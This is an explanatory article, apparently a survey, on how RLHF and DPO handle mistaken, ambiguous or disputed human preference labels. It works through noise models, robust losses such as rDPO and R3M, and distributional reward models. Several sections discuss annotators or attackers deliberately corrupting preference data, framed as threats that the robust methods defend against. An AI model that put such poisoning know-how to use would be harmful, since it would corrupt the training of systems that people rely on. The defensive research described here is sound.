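# Ambivalent and ill-defined human preference labels: what models of outlier noise leave out

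## How human comparisons become a training signal, and how a label can be uncertain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. That training does not distinguish useful replies from useless ones, and nobody has found a formula for usefulness, but people can often tell which of two replies is better. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert writes that one of the core intuitions behind the method is that judging answers is far easier than writing good ones. Annotators therefore compare thousands of replies, and developers convert their comparisons into a numerical target for training.

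A preference label is the basic record of which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator, a person paid or asked to judge, found better. It does not include the annotator's reasons, which matter because every method for handling problematic labels assumes something about what causes the problems.

### Collecting the labels

MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 answer pairs, contains the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025), a study of why annotators disagree, quotes parts of the two answers. One is 356 words long and gives a numbered list of factors to consider, beginning with style. The other is 53 words long and says the choice ultimately depends on personal preference.

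An annotator reads the prompt and both answers, then picks the better one. In MultiPref, annotators could also call a tie, or mark a preference as significant or slight. Other projects use forced choice, where the annotator must pick one option and cannot answer "tie", "unsure" or "both".

Labs collect comparisons in different ways. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model, chose at each turn which of two replies to continue from, and marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint. Anthropic's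 researchers then dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, as plain choices of one answer over the other. According to Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone trains on pairs marked only "chosen" and "rejected", whatever finer scale the annotators used.

### From labels to scores

A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to give each answer a score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, so that the output is a single number instead of a prediction of the next word. Write r(A) for the score of answer A to some prompt. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

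P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the margin, r(A) − r(B), so adding ten to every score does not change it.

Suppose a reward model scores the short necklace answer 1.4 and the long one 0.4. The margin is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 labels in 100 will favour the short answer. A margin of 0 would mean an even split, and a margin of 3 would mean about 95 in 100.

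Fitting goes the other way, from labels to scores. The training program adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, a label for the short answer adds 0.31 to this loss, while a label for the long answer adds 1.31. The strength of the correction to the margin is one minus the probability that the model gave to the label, so it is 0.27 for the expected label and 0.73 for the surprising one. The label that contradicts the current scores therefore produces a correction almost three times as strong as the label that agrees with them, whether the annotator thought carefully or clicked the wrong button.

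If 100 people labelled the necklace pair and 73 chose the short answer, the best-fitting margin would be log(73/27), or about 1. A single label has no best-fitting margin, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Labels on other pairs limit the margin, because the same network scores thousands of answers. For example, a label favouring the longer answer to a similar question about a watch will reduce the necklace margin. The final margin therefore reflects labels on many pairs that the network treats as alike.

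Developers then use the scores to train the language model. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty of strength β keeps the language model close to its original version. One reason for the penalty is that the scores are reliable only for answers similar to those the annotators saw.

### Skipping the reward model

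Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised training problem has an exact solution. The best language model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning this around gives the score in terms of the probabilities:

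r(A) = β log[π(A) / π₀(A)] + c.

Here π(A) is the trained model's probability of producing answer A, π₀(A) is the starting model's, and c depends only on the prompt. Both necklace answers share a prompt, so c cancels out of the margin, leaving only language-model probabilities. DPO puts this margin into the Bradley–Terry formula and minimises the same loss as before, this time adjusting the language model directly.

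If β = 0.1, a margin of 1 in favour of the short answer means that the ratio of its probability to the long answer's has grown by a factor of e^10, or roughly 22,000. Small changes per word can produce this factor because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. Spread evenly over the 409 words of the two answers, the change is about 2.5 percent per word.

DPO removes the separate reward-modeling stage but keeps the same labels and the same assumption linking them to scores, so a doubtful label is as much of a problem for DPO as for a reward model.

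### One label, or a vote

Most pairs get only one label. Ouyang and colleagues give cost as the reason, and acknowledge that repeated labels could have shown where their contractors disagreed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, also usually collected one label per comparison, to cover more comparisons. Single labels are common enough that *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on MultiPref, randomly picks one of the four labels on each pair "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

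Single labels still give some evidence of how opinion divides. If the reward model treats many pairs as similar, it can learn from their combined labels that short answers to gift questions win about three times in four. But a single label doesn't show how settled the preference is on an individual pair. Nobody can tell from it whether a second annotator would have chosen the long necklace answer, or whether the first would have chosen it a week later.

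When a dataset has several labels per pair, developers commonly merge them by majority vote. This makes statistical sense when there is a right answer. If three annotators each err independently one time in five, their majority is wrong only about one time in ten. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent.

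A majority vote also discards how the annotators split. Suppose three annotators choose the short necklace answer and one chooses the long. Training on all four labels moves the margin toward log 3, about 1.1, which corresponds to a predicted share of 75 percent for the short answer. After a vote, the dataset holds one label for the short answer, as it would if all four had agreed. A two-two split has no majority, so some convention has to settle it. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined a corpus with two experts per item and found that they disagreed on 50.1 percent of items, so a convention would have decided the expert label for about half the corpus. Ties are often dropped as well. *ResponseRank* excludes them from both training and evaluation, though they make up about 26 percent of the labels in its filtered copy of MultiPref.

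Outsiders can seldom recover individual annotators' labels once they have been merged. *Whose Gold?* reports that few preference datasets keep each annotator's label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two labels per pair, so it could use only a small part of one of its four source datasets, where most comparisons had a label from only one person.

### How the same label can arise

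Suppose the dataset records that the 53-word necklace answer is better. At least seven different histories could lie behind that record.

The annotator may have preferred the long answer but chosen the other by mistake, after misreading the screen or judging in haste. Inexperience can have a similar effect. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024) gives the example of an untrained annotator who favours a household robot's quick way of doing a job and overlooks the damage it could do to property. The paper also considers annotators who enter wrong labels on purpose. Such an annotator might choose the worse necklace answer to degrade the model, but the paper describes more serious cases, such as someone marking hate speech as acceptable in the training data of a content moderation system.

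Or the annotator may not have wanted to choose, though a forced-choice task records a label anyway. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) collects several explanations for this reluctance from psychology, philosophy and economics. The study asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. One explanation is indifference, where the two options seem about equally good and the choice doesn't matter. Another is ambivalence, which comes from conflict between the options' good and bad points. An ambivalent annotator sees that the long answer gives the buyer something to work with and that the short one respects the buyer's time, but cannot rank the two considerations. People may also hesitate because both options are bad or because both are attractive.

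Annotators with different tastes can disagree even when none of them hesitates. If one firmly prefers brief replies and another thorough ones, the label depends on which of them happened to get the pair. Zhang and colleagues put the necklace pair in this class, as a disagreement about verbosity.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. It is easy to confuse with indifference, but an indifferent annotator has compared the two answers and judged them equally good. An annotator with a non-attitude has made no such judgement and picks an answer because the task requires a choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from survey research, where people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, either to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

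Last, the instruction itself may be unclear. Competent annotators can reasonably interpret "Choose the more helpful answer" in different ways. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Two annotators with identical tastes could agree that the long necklace answer is more informative and the short one easier to act on, and still give opposite labels. Developers do not always try to remove this ambiguity. The Anthropic project largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about helpfulness. Stiennon and colleagues gave their annotators six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, and told them there were no hard and fast rules for weighing one against another.

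These histories can combine, and they may be impossible to distinguish from the labels alone. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a result of this kind for anonymous forced choices. Suppose the labels on the necklace pair divide evenly. Every annotator might waver and pick either answer half the time. Half of them might always want the short answer and half the long one. Or nobody might have a preference, and each person picks at random because the form has no option for a tie. The expected labels are the same in all three cases, so the Bradley–Terry model fits each with a margin of zero.

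### Which of these is noise?

On the outlier view, troublesome labels are rare departures from one true preference. Bukharin and colleagues formalize this view with a single true reward for all the data and a correction term that is zero for most labels. They include a broad range of causes, among them personal bias, ambiguous context and lack of training. They say in a footnote that their setting is a special case of label uncertainty and does not cover every source of it.

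The main question is therefore which of the seven histories may be treated as noise around one true preference. A label can be noise only if there is a preference for it to depart from. Ghafouri and colleagues describe three assumptions behind the usual pipeline: each person has a preference about the answer, the task captures it, and pooling the labels of people who disagree recovers the true signal.

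Four alternatives to the outlier view each give up some part of that picture:

- A label is one draw from a range of opinions, and a model should learn the range as well as its average.
- Indecision is an answer of its own, which annotators should be able to give and models should represent.
- Some labels record no settled preference, so researchers should check that an opinion exists before they model it.
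- The standard of judgement is at fault, and opposite labels may be sound answers to different readings of the same instruction.

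## The view that a few labels are wrong and the rest can be trusted

Some preference labels are mistakes. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) list haste, inexperience, inattention, low effort and sabotage among the causes. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) add that somebody may alter the labels after the annotators have finished.

When a person hits the wrong button on the necklace pair, the dataset records the answer they did not prefer. The label is a mistake, not evidence of an unusual taste in gift advice. A saboteur's label deserves even less weight. If most troublesome labels are like these, developers should find them, discount them, and train on the rest as before.

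### Why a few bad labels can do so much damage

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, labels that the model finds unlikely have the largest effect, so mistakes matter most once the model has learned a clear preference. When the model favours a unanimously preferred answer by a margin of 3, a correct label raises the margin with a gradient of size 0.05 and a mistaken label lowers it with a gradient of size 0.95, so one mistake offsets about 20 correct labels. If one label in 20 is wrong, the best-fitting margin is log 19, or about 2.9, even though the preference is unanimous.

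Wrong labels also affect the scores of other answers, because the same network scores every answer. Bukharin and colleagues point out that fitting the wrong labels may make a model fit the correct ones less well. Later training can make this worse, since it pushes the language model toward the highest-scoring answers, including those that score highly by mistake.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels by reversing some of them. They used DPO to train Pythia-1B, a small language model, on HH Golden, a dataset with a wide gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers. The trained model's win rate against its starting version, as judged by an LLM, was 87 percent with the original labels and 34 percent with a tenth of them reversed. On UltraFeedback, where the two answers are closer in quality, reversing the same share lowered the win rate from 67 to 60 percent.

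Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) say in *ROPO* that 20 to 40 percent of preference labels are noisy, and Cao and colleagues cite the same range. That much noise makes robustness urgent, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors are few. Liang and colleagues also count ambiguous preferences as noise, so their range doesn't measure how many labels are mistakes.

### Random flips at a known rate

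The simplest noise model starts from a true label and reverses it at random. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label flips with the same probability ε, below one half, and that the developer knows ε. Write m for the margin in favour of the answer that the label records as better. The probability of that label is then

P(label) = (1 − ε) σ(m) + ε (1 − σ(m)).

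A developer can train on this formula directly by minimising −log P(label), as several newer methods do. Chowdhury and colleagues focus on two other losses, which both start from the ordinary DPO loss, L(m) = −log σ(m).

Label-smoothed DPO, which Mitchell described in 2023 as "conservative DPO", mixes in some of the opposite label:

(1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m).

With ε = 0.1, each label gives a weight of 0.9 to the recorded answer and 0.1 to the other. The label's pull on the margin is 0.1 weaker than in ordinary DPO. It reaches zero at a margin of 2.2, where the model predicts the label with 90 percent probability, and reverses beyond that point, so a single label can no longer push the margin up without limit.

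Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, rDPO, subtracts the opposite label instead:

[(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

This strengthens the pull of every label, including the wrong ones, but averaging over the label noise recovers the loss on the true label. Let m now be the margin in favour of the answer that is truly preferred. With probability 1 − ε the dataset records the true label, and the numerator is (1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m). With probability ε it records the opposite, and the numerator is (1 − ε)L(−m) − εL(m). Weighting the two cases by their probabilities and adding them cancels the L(−m) terms and leaves (1 − 2ε)L(m). Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L(m), the loss on the true label.

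The same assumption leads to opposite corrections. Suppose everybody prefers the short necklace answer and one label in ten is a slip. Ordinary DPO converges to a margin of log 9, or about 2.2. Label smoothing converges to about 1.5, because it moves the labels further toward an even split than the slips already have. rDPO cancels out the slips, so the margin grows without limit, as it should for a unanimous preference. On a pair that really divides people, the same correction would overstate the size of the majority.

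The correction requires more labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for rDPO that is 1/(1 − 2ε) times the bound for DPO on clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. To match the clean-label bound, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10 percent and 25 times as many at 40 percent. The paper's performance guarantee assumes a simplified model, linear in fixed features of the answers, and a starting model whose answers cover those features well.

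They tested the method by having GPT-2 large continue the openings of film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, so they knew the correct label for each, and then flipped 40 percent of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the mean reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for label-smoothed DPO and 0.99 for rDPO, the same as for DPO trained on clean labels. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with ε set to 0.1, rDPO improved Llama-2-7b's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers by 51 percent over the starting model, compared with 46 percent for DPO and 39 percent for label-smoothed DPO.

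The review experiment closely matches the theory because every pair has a correct label and the flips are random. Real datasets have no stated flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation, but the held-out labels will usually contain the same kind of errors.

### A fraction that an attacker controls

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that an attacker inspects the whole dataset and then changes up to a fraction ε of it in any way. If the dataset has 10,000 pairs and ε is 5 percent, the attacker can alter the answers as well as the labels in 500 pairs, and can choose all 500 from a single topic, whereas random flips affect every topic equally.

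Mandal and colleagues call this Huber contamination, after the statistician Peter Huber. Huber's own 1964 model is milder. A fraction ε of the data comes from an unknown wrong source, but nobody chooses which records to corrupt after seeing them.

Their defence is trimmed maximum likelihood. The algorithm fits a reward function, keeps the fraction 1 − ε of the labels that fit best, refits on those, and repeats until the fit stops improving. It then builds a set of reward functions compatible with the data and looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable of them.

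The resulting bound on lost performance is almost proportional to ε when the data cover all the relevant situations evenly. Under weaker assumptions about coverage, it depends on √ε or the fourth root of ε. With the fourth root, cutting the corruption from 1 percent to 0.01 percent reduces that factor only from 0.32 to 0.10.

Collecting more data cannot remove this error. If an attacker may have changed up to 5 in every 100 labels on the necklace pair, a recorded share of 73 percent for the short answer could come from any true share from 68 to 78 percent, even with a million labels.

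The proofs require a reward that is linear in known features, and the algorithm needs ε as an input. Mandal and colleagues intend the model to cover noise from human subjectivity as well as from attacks, so an honest judgement that fits badly is as likely to be trimmed as a malicious one.

### Sparse outliers and the R3M method

Bukharin and colleagues take a different approach in their method, R3M. They do not fix a flip rate or a corrupted fraction in advance. Instead, they give every label its own correction term, δ, and assume that the true value of δ is zero for most labels. The probability of a recorded label becomes

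P(label) = σ(m + δ).

With δ = 0 this is the Bradley–Terry model. If a label favours the long necklace answer while the scores favour the short one by 3, the margin for the recorded answer is −3 and the label has a probability of 5 percent under that model. Setting δ to 4 raises the probability to 73 percent, so the correction accounts for the label without any change to the scores.

Without a penalty, the corrections could fit every label by themselves, and the reward model would learn nothing. R3M therefore adds an ℓ1 penalty, λ|δ|, to the loss for each label, with λ between 0 and 1. Because this penalty grows in direct proportion to the size of δ, even a small correction must lower the rest of the loss by more than the penalty it adds, and many corrections end up at exactly zero.

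Training alternates between the corrections and the scores. With the scores fixed, the best δ for a label minimises

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|.

Raising δ slightly reduces the first term at a rate of 1 − σ(m + δ) and increases the penalty at a rate of λ. The two rates balance when σ(m + δ) = 1 − λ, which means m + δ = log(1/λ − 1). If m is already above that value, no correction is worth its cost. The solution is therefore

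δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0).

R3M flags a label when the reward model gives it a probability below 1 − λ. With λ = 0.75, the threshold is 25 percent, which corresponds to a margin of −1.1. A label with a margin of −3 gets a correction of 1.9, which raises its probability to 25 percent.

The algorithm then holds δ fixed and adjusts the scores. A label's pull on the margin is now 1 − σ(m + δ), which equals λ for a flagged label and is at most λ for any other. R3M therefore amounts to ordinary training with each label's pull capped at λ. Flagged labels still affect the scores, and they do so more strongly than labels the model already predicts.

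The table compares a label's pull on the margin under the different losses, with ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.75. A positive number means the label moves the margin toward the recorded answer.

| Loss | Model gives the label 95% | 73% | 27% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Label-smoothed DPO | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| rDPO | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 1.08 |
| Flip formula, used directly | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
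| R3M | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Only the flip formula gives a label less influence as it becomes very surprising. R3M leaves the first three columns unchanged and reduces the last by about a fifth.

### What the R3M theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.4 is Bukharin and colleagues' main theoretical result. It concerns a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and answers and a separate score for each combination. Let n be the number of labels, s the number of outliers and k the number of prompt–answer combinations. With λ = 1/n, they prove that, with high probability,

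(squared error of the scores) + (1/n) × (sum of squared errors in δ) ≤ (4/γ²) × (4s + C₀k)/n.

The error of the scores is an average over the pairs in the dataset. C₀ is a constant, and γ is a positive number that shrinks as the permitted scores and corrections get larger.

The result assumes that a single true reward with scores of limited size lies behind all the labels, that at most s labels have a nonzero δ, and that no δ exceeds a fixed limit. For the error to vanish as data accumulate, s must also grow more slowly than n. The share of outliers must therefore shrink as the dataset grows, because even a constant share of 1 percent keeps the error bound above zero. When s is no larger than k, the error bound shrinks at the same rate as it would with clean data.

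The setting λ = 1/n has a consequence that Bukharin and colleagues do not mention. The theorem uses the average loss over all n labels, so each label contributes

(1/n) × [−log σ(m + δ)] + λ|δ|.

Raising δ above zero reduces the first term at a rate of (1/n)(1 − σ(m + δ)), which is always less than 1/n, but increases the penalty at a rate of λ, which equals 1/n. A negative δ raises both terms. The best value of δ is therefore zero for every label, however surprising.

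The closed-form update gives the same result. It uses the loss on a single label, without the factor 1/n, so the theorem's λ corresponds to a value of 1 in the update. Since log(1/λ − 1) falls toward minus infinity as λ approaches 1, the maximum is always zero.

At the theorem's setting, then, R3M flags no labels, and its estimate of the scores is the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate, subject to the limit on their size. The theorem is correct for R3M, but it applies equally to standard training, so it gives no reason to prefer either method.

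This is less strange than it sounds, because errors of limited size do little harm when their share of the labels shrinks toward zero. If the true margin on the necklace pair is 1 and 100 of 10,000 labels wrongly switch from the short answer to the long one, the fitted margin drops to about 0.95. With 1,000 such errors in a million labels, it is about 0.995, so ordinary training approaches the true margin without identifying any outliers.

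Bukharin and colleagues also present the theorem as showing that R3M can identify outliers. But the theorem bounds the error in the estimated δ only as an average over all n labels. If nearly every true δ is zero and the rest are limited in size, estimating every δ as zero also makes that average small, even though it identifies no outliers.

A slightly smaller λ would not fix the argument. The proof needs λ to be at least as large as the fastest rate at which any correction could reduce the average loss, and it uses 1/n as a safe upper bound on that rate. The theorem's limits on scores and corrections allow a somewhat lower bound, but every estimated δ is still zero when λ equals that bound. The case for R3M's corrections therefore depends on the experiments, where λ ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 for a single label, or 0.1/n to 0.9/n on the theorem's scale.

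Bukharin and colleagues concede in their footnote that the outlier setting "does not cover all possible sources of uncertainties". They also note that R3M may treat labels as outliers where the true reward changes too abruptly for the network to fit. A large δ shows that a label fits badly, which can happen even when the label is correct.

### The 2024 experiments

The first experiments used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. A computer program produced the labels from a known reward, and the researchers corrupted them in three ways. "Stochastic" labels became more random when the two movements were close in reward. "Myopic" labels gave too much weight to the most recent moments. "Irrational" labels reversed the clearest comparisons. The researchers tested each type of noise at three strengths, and R3M achieved a higher average return than the standard loss in every combination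 but one.

The exception was HalfCheetah with 6 percent of its labels reversed, where the standard method reached 94 percent of the return available with the true reward and R3M reached 90 percent. With 25 percent reversed, both did poorly. The standard method fell to 9 percent and R3M to 21 percent. Results also varied widely between the ten training runs in many settings.

The stochastic results are harder to explain as the removal of outliers. Those labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the true δ is zero for every label. The model's rewards are all divided by a constant, but this does not change which behaviour is best. R3M still raised the return from 41 to 65 percent for Hopper and from 67 to 85 percent for Ant at the middle noise level. The best λ for both was 0.1, at which R3M flags every label that the model gives less than a 90 percent chance. The flatter loss seems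 to have helped for some reason other than removing outliers.

The second set used human labels and Llama-2 7B, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. Each win rate compares the trained model with the same model before preference training.

| Method | Dialogue | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO with dropout | 61.9% | 53.9% |
| Data filtering, then DPO | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| R3M with DPO | 64.1% | 62.1% |

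The filtering method trains one DPO model, discards the pairs with a small or negative learned margin, and trains again, which takes twice the compute. It was slightly ahead of R3M on summarization and far behind on dialogue. Each test used 800 prompts, so R3M's lead over DPO on dialogue is 34 prompts. That gap would be a little under two standard errors if the two win rates came from independent samples, so the evidence only slightly favours R3M.

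R3M flagged 1.2 percent of the dialogue labels and 10.8 percent of the summarization labels. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that both datasets contain noisy preferences and that the summarization data may contain more. Claude 3 agreed with the flagged labels less often than with the others, though disagreement from a second model cannot prove that a label is wrong. Bukharin and colleagues also reversed some of the human labels at random, and R3M still outperformed DPO on both tasks.

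### Annotators who err at different rates

Newer methods no longer assume one known error rate, but they still assume one true preference. Cao and colleagues give each annotator a reliability, the probability that their label matches the true preference. Their algorithm, RE-PO, estimates the reliabilities while it trains the language model.

Suppose the model gives a label a 27 percent chance of being the true preference. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the label is correct at 77 percent. If the reliability is 0.6, the probability is only 36 percent. RE-PO uses this probability to divide the training weight between the recorded label and its opposite. It then sets each annotator's reliability to the average probability that their labels are correct, and repeats both steps. This amounts to training on the flip formula with a separate ε for each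 annotator.

Cao and colleagues applied the method to DPO and three related losses, using Mistral and Llama 3 models. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, rose by up to 7 points, and the researchers also found gains on MultiPref. Their theorem shows that the procedure recovers each annotator's true reliability, but only if the model's predictions already match the true preferences. In practice, the model is trained on the same labels it helps to grade, and an annotator with unusual but consistent tastes may look unreliable.

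In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues present RGPO, a method that takes several labels on each pair and estimates the annotators' reliabilities together with the true label. It then gives more weight in training to the pairs on which annotators agree. They report better results than widely used alternatives.

In a summary for general readers, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks are subjective and that people may apply different standards. But in their method, they assume that every pair of answers has a hidden true preference, which reflects a real difference in quality. This lets them treat differences in standards as differences in reliability, and the pairs where standards differ most have the least influence on the model.

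### Pairs that invite more errors

Xu and colleagues criticise both the fixed flip rate and the assumption of sparse outliers because some comparisons are harder than others. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate ε for each pair, using the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is for the language model, and the model's current scores. Long or convoluted answers are more tiring to compare, so errors should be more common in those pairs.

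With 40 percent of UltraFeedback's labels reversed, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with FA-DPO picked the better answer in 79 percent of clean test pairs, compared with 67 percent for the next best method. In the same test on Pythia-1B, rDPO scored 48 percent, below ordinary DPO's 52 percent, although it had fully recovered from 40 percent random flips in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment. A correction designed for evenly spread errors can evidently do worse than no correction when the errors cluster.

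These tests suited FA-DPO well because Xu and colleagues generated the reversals with a formula based on the same kinds of features it uses to detect them. When they added no errors to UltraFeedback, FA-DPO improved Pythia-1B's accuracy from 68 to 73 percent, but its win rate was 66.9 percent, compared with 67.0 percent for DPO. The method also gives no weight to a pair whose estimated ε is one half. Xu and colleagues interpret that value as inherent ambiguity and regard dropping such pairs as a benefit.

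In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) looked for cases where error detection fails. They corrupted 10 to 40 percent of the labels for simulated robots and tested RIME, a leading method for filtering out wrong labels. In one version the errors fell on pairs of similar movements, and in another on pairs that the reward model scored almost equally. In most of their settings, methods with no filter did better than RIME.

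The likely reason is that RIME looks for labels that conflict strongly with the reward model's prediction, and a wrong label on a close pair conflicts with it only slightly. R3M has the same limitation. With λ = 0.75, it never flags a label to which the model gives a 45 percent chance. However, when Li and colleagues based the errors on the size of the robots' movements, RIME handled them better than random errors on one robot and worse on another.

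They also used language models as annotators and found that the errors resembled this feature-dependent noise. In a dataset labeled by an LLM judge, the mistakes may therefore be concentrated where a filter is least likely to find them.

### Reweighting without a known error rate

Other methods adjust the weight of each label without estimating who made the errors or how often. *ROPO*, by Liang and colleagues, alternates between training with a noise-tolerant loss and filtering out doubtful labels. In the 2025 version of the paper, they tested the method on random flips and four more realistic kinds of noise, and its lead over other methods grew as the noise increased.

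In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) train a second, small network to choose the weights. They start from the best DPO margin for answer A, which is log(q/(1 − q)) when a share q of the labels on a pair favours A. Weighting labels for A by g₁ and labels for B by g₂ adds log(g₁/g₂) to that margin, so suitable weights can cancel any shift caused by label errors.

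Finding those weights normally requires some labels known to be clean, and Qu and colleagues' theorem assumes access to the clean preferences. Their practical method uses a consistency test instead. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back into English, keeps the two answers unchanged, and favours weights under which the model's preference between them stays the same. On summarization and dialogue data with randomly flipped labels, the method improved on several versions of DPO, most clearly at medium and high noise rates.

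Consistency is weaker evidence than a clean label. A model that always ranks the longer answer about the necklace higher will pass the consistency test however the question is worded, even if most people want the short one.

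## The view that a label is one draw from a range of opinions

Suppose 73 of 100 careful people choose the short necklace answer. The methods described so far look for one true preference and treat the other 27 labels as departures from it. Other researchers accept all 100 labels as correct. They treat each label as a record of what one person thought on one occasion, and they aim to learn how opinion divides. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that, where the uncertainty is genuine, the distribution of annotators' labels is the ground truth.

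On this view, a single score can fit the labels and still hide disagreement among annotators. A margin of zero can mean that everybody likes both answers equally, or that each answer pleases half the annotators and annoys the other half. The scores can't be used to tell these cases apart, but a language model can safely give either answer in the first case, while in the second it will annoy many users whichever it gives.

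### How a single score combines different opinions

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was, how they read the instructions, or a passing error of judgement. An ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so it has to combine labels from every context into one score.

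They prove that the resulting scores rank answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average share of the vote in comparisons with the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer.

The vote shares in this example come from their appendix. Suppose the necklace prompt has three answers: the short one, the long one, and a padded version of the long one that repeats its advice. Of 100 annotators, 60 rank them short, long, padded; 30 rank them long, padded, short; and 10 rank them padded, long, short.

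| Answer | Votes against short | Votes against long | Votes against padded | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60 | 60 | 60% |
| Long | 40 | – | 90 | 65% |
| Padded | 40 | 10 | – | 25% |

The short answer beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40, but the long answer has the highest Borda count because it beats the padded one by so much. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put the long answer about 0.15 above the short one. They predict that 54 percent of people will prefer the long answer to the short one, but only 40 percent do. Without the padded answer in the dataset, the short one would have come first.

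A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose it among the known defects of Borda count. Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If 20 of the people who like the short answer best pretended to prefer the padded answer to the long one, the long answer's count would fall to 55 percent and the short answer would win.

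When a prompt has only two answers, the Borda count is the share of the vote, so the majority's choice wins. But the majority's choice can lose when annotators rank several answers at a time, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT.

The option most annotators prefer can still be worse on average, because a label doesn't record how much the choice matters to the annotator. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. Suppose that, of 100 users, 80 each lose 1 point of value from seeing the information and the other 20 each gain 20 points. Including it gains users an average of 3.2 points each, but the labels favor leaving it out by 80 to 20.

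No method that uses only comparisons can always identify which answer is better on average. Suppose half the annotators value answer B at 3 points more than answer A, and the other half value it at 1 point less. B is then better by 1 point on average. If the gaps are instead 1 point more and 3 points less, A is better by 1 point on average. The labels split evenly in both cases, so no algorithm can use them to tell the two cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem covers every method that learns from such labels, including their own.

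They also identify a case in which ordinary scores do rank answers by average value. Apart from a mild technical condition, it requires that hidden context shift the value of each answer by an independent random amount, drawn from the same distribution for every answer. The ranking can be wrong when some answers divide people more than others.

### Giving each answer a mean and a variance

A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of scores. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' simplest version, the network produces two numbers for each answer, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. A label depends on one random draw from each answer's normal distribution, and the answer with the higher draw wins. This gives

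P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve similar to the logistic function. Training minimises −log P over the recorded labels.

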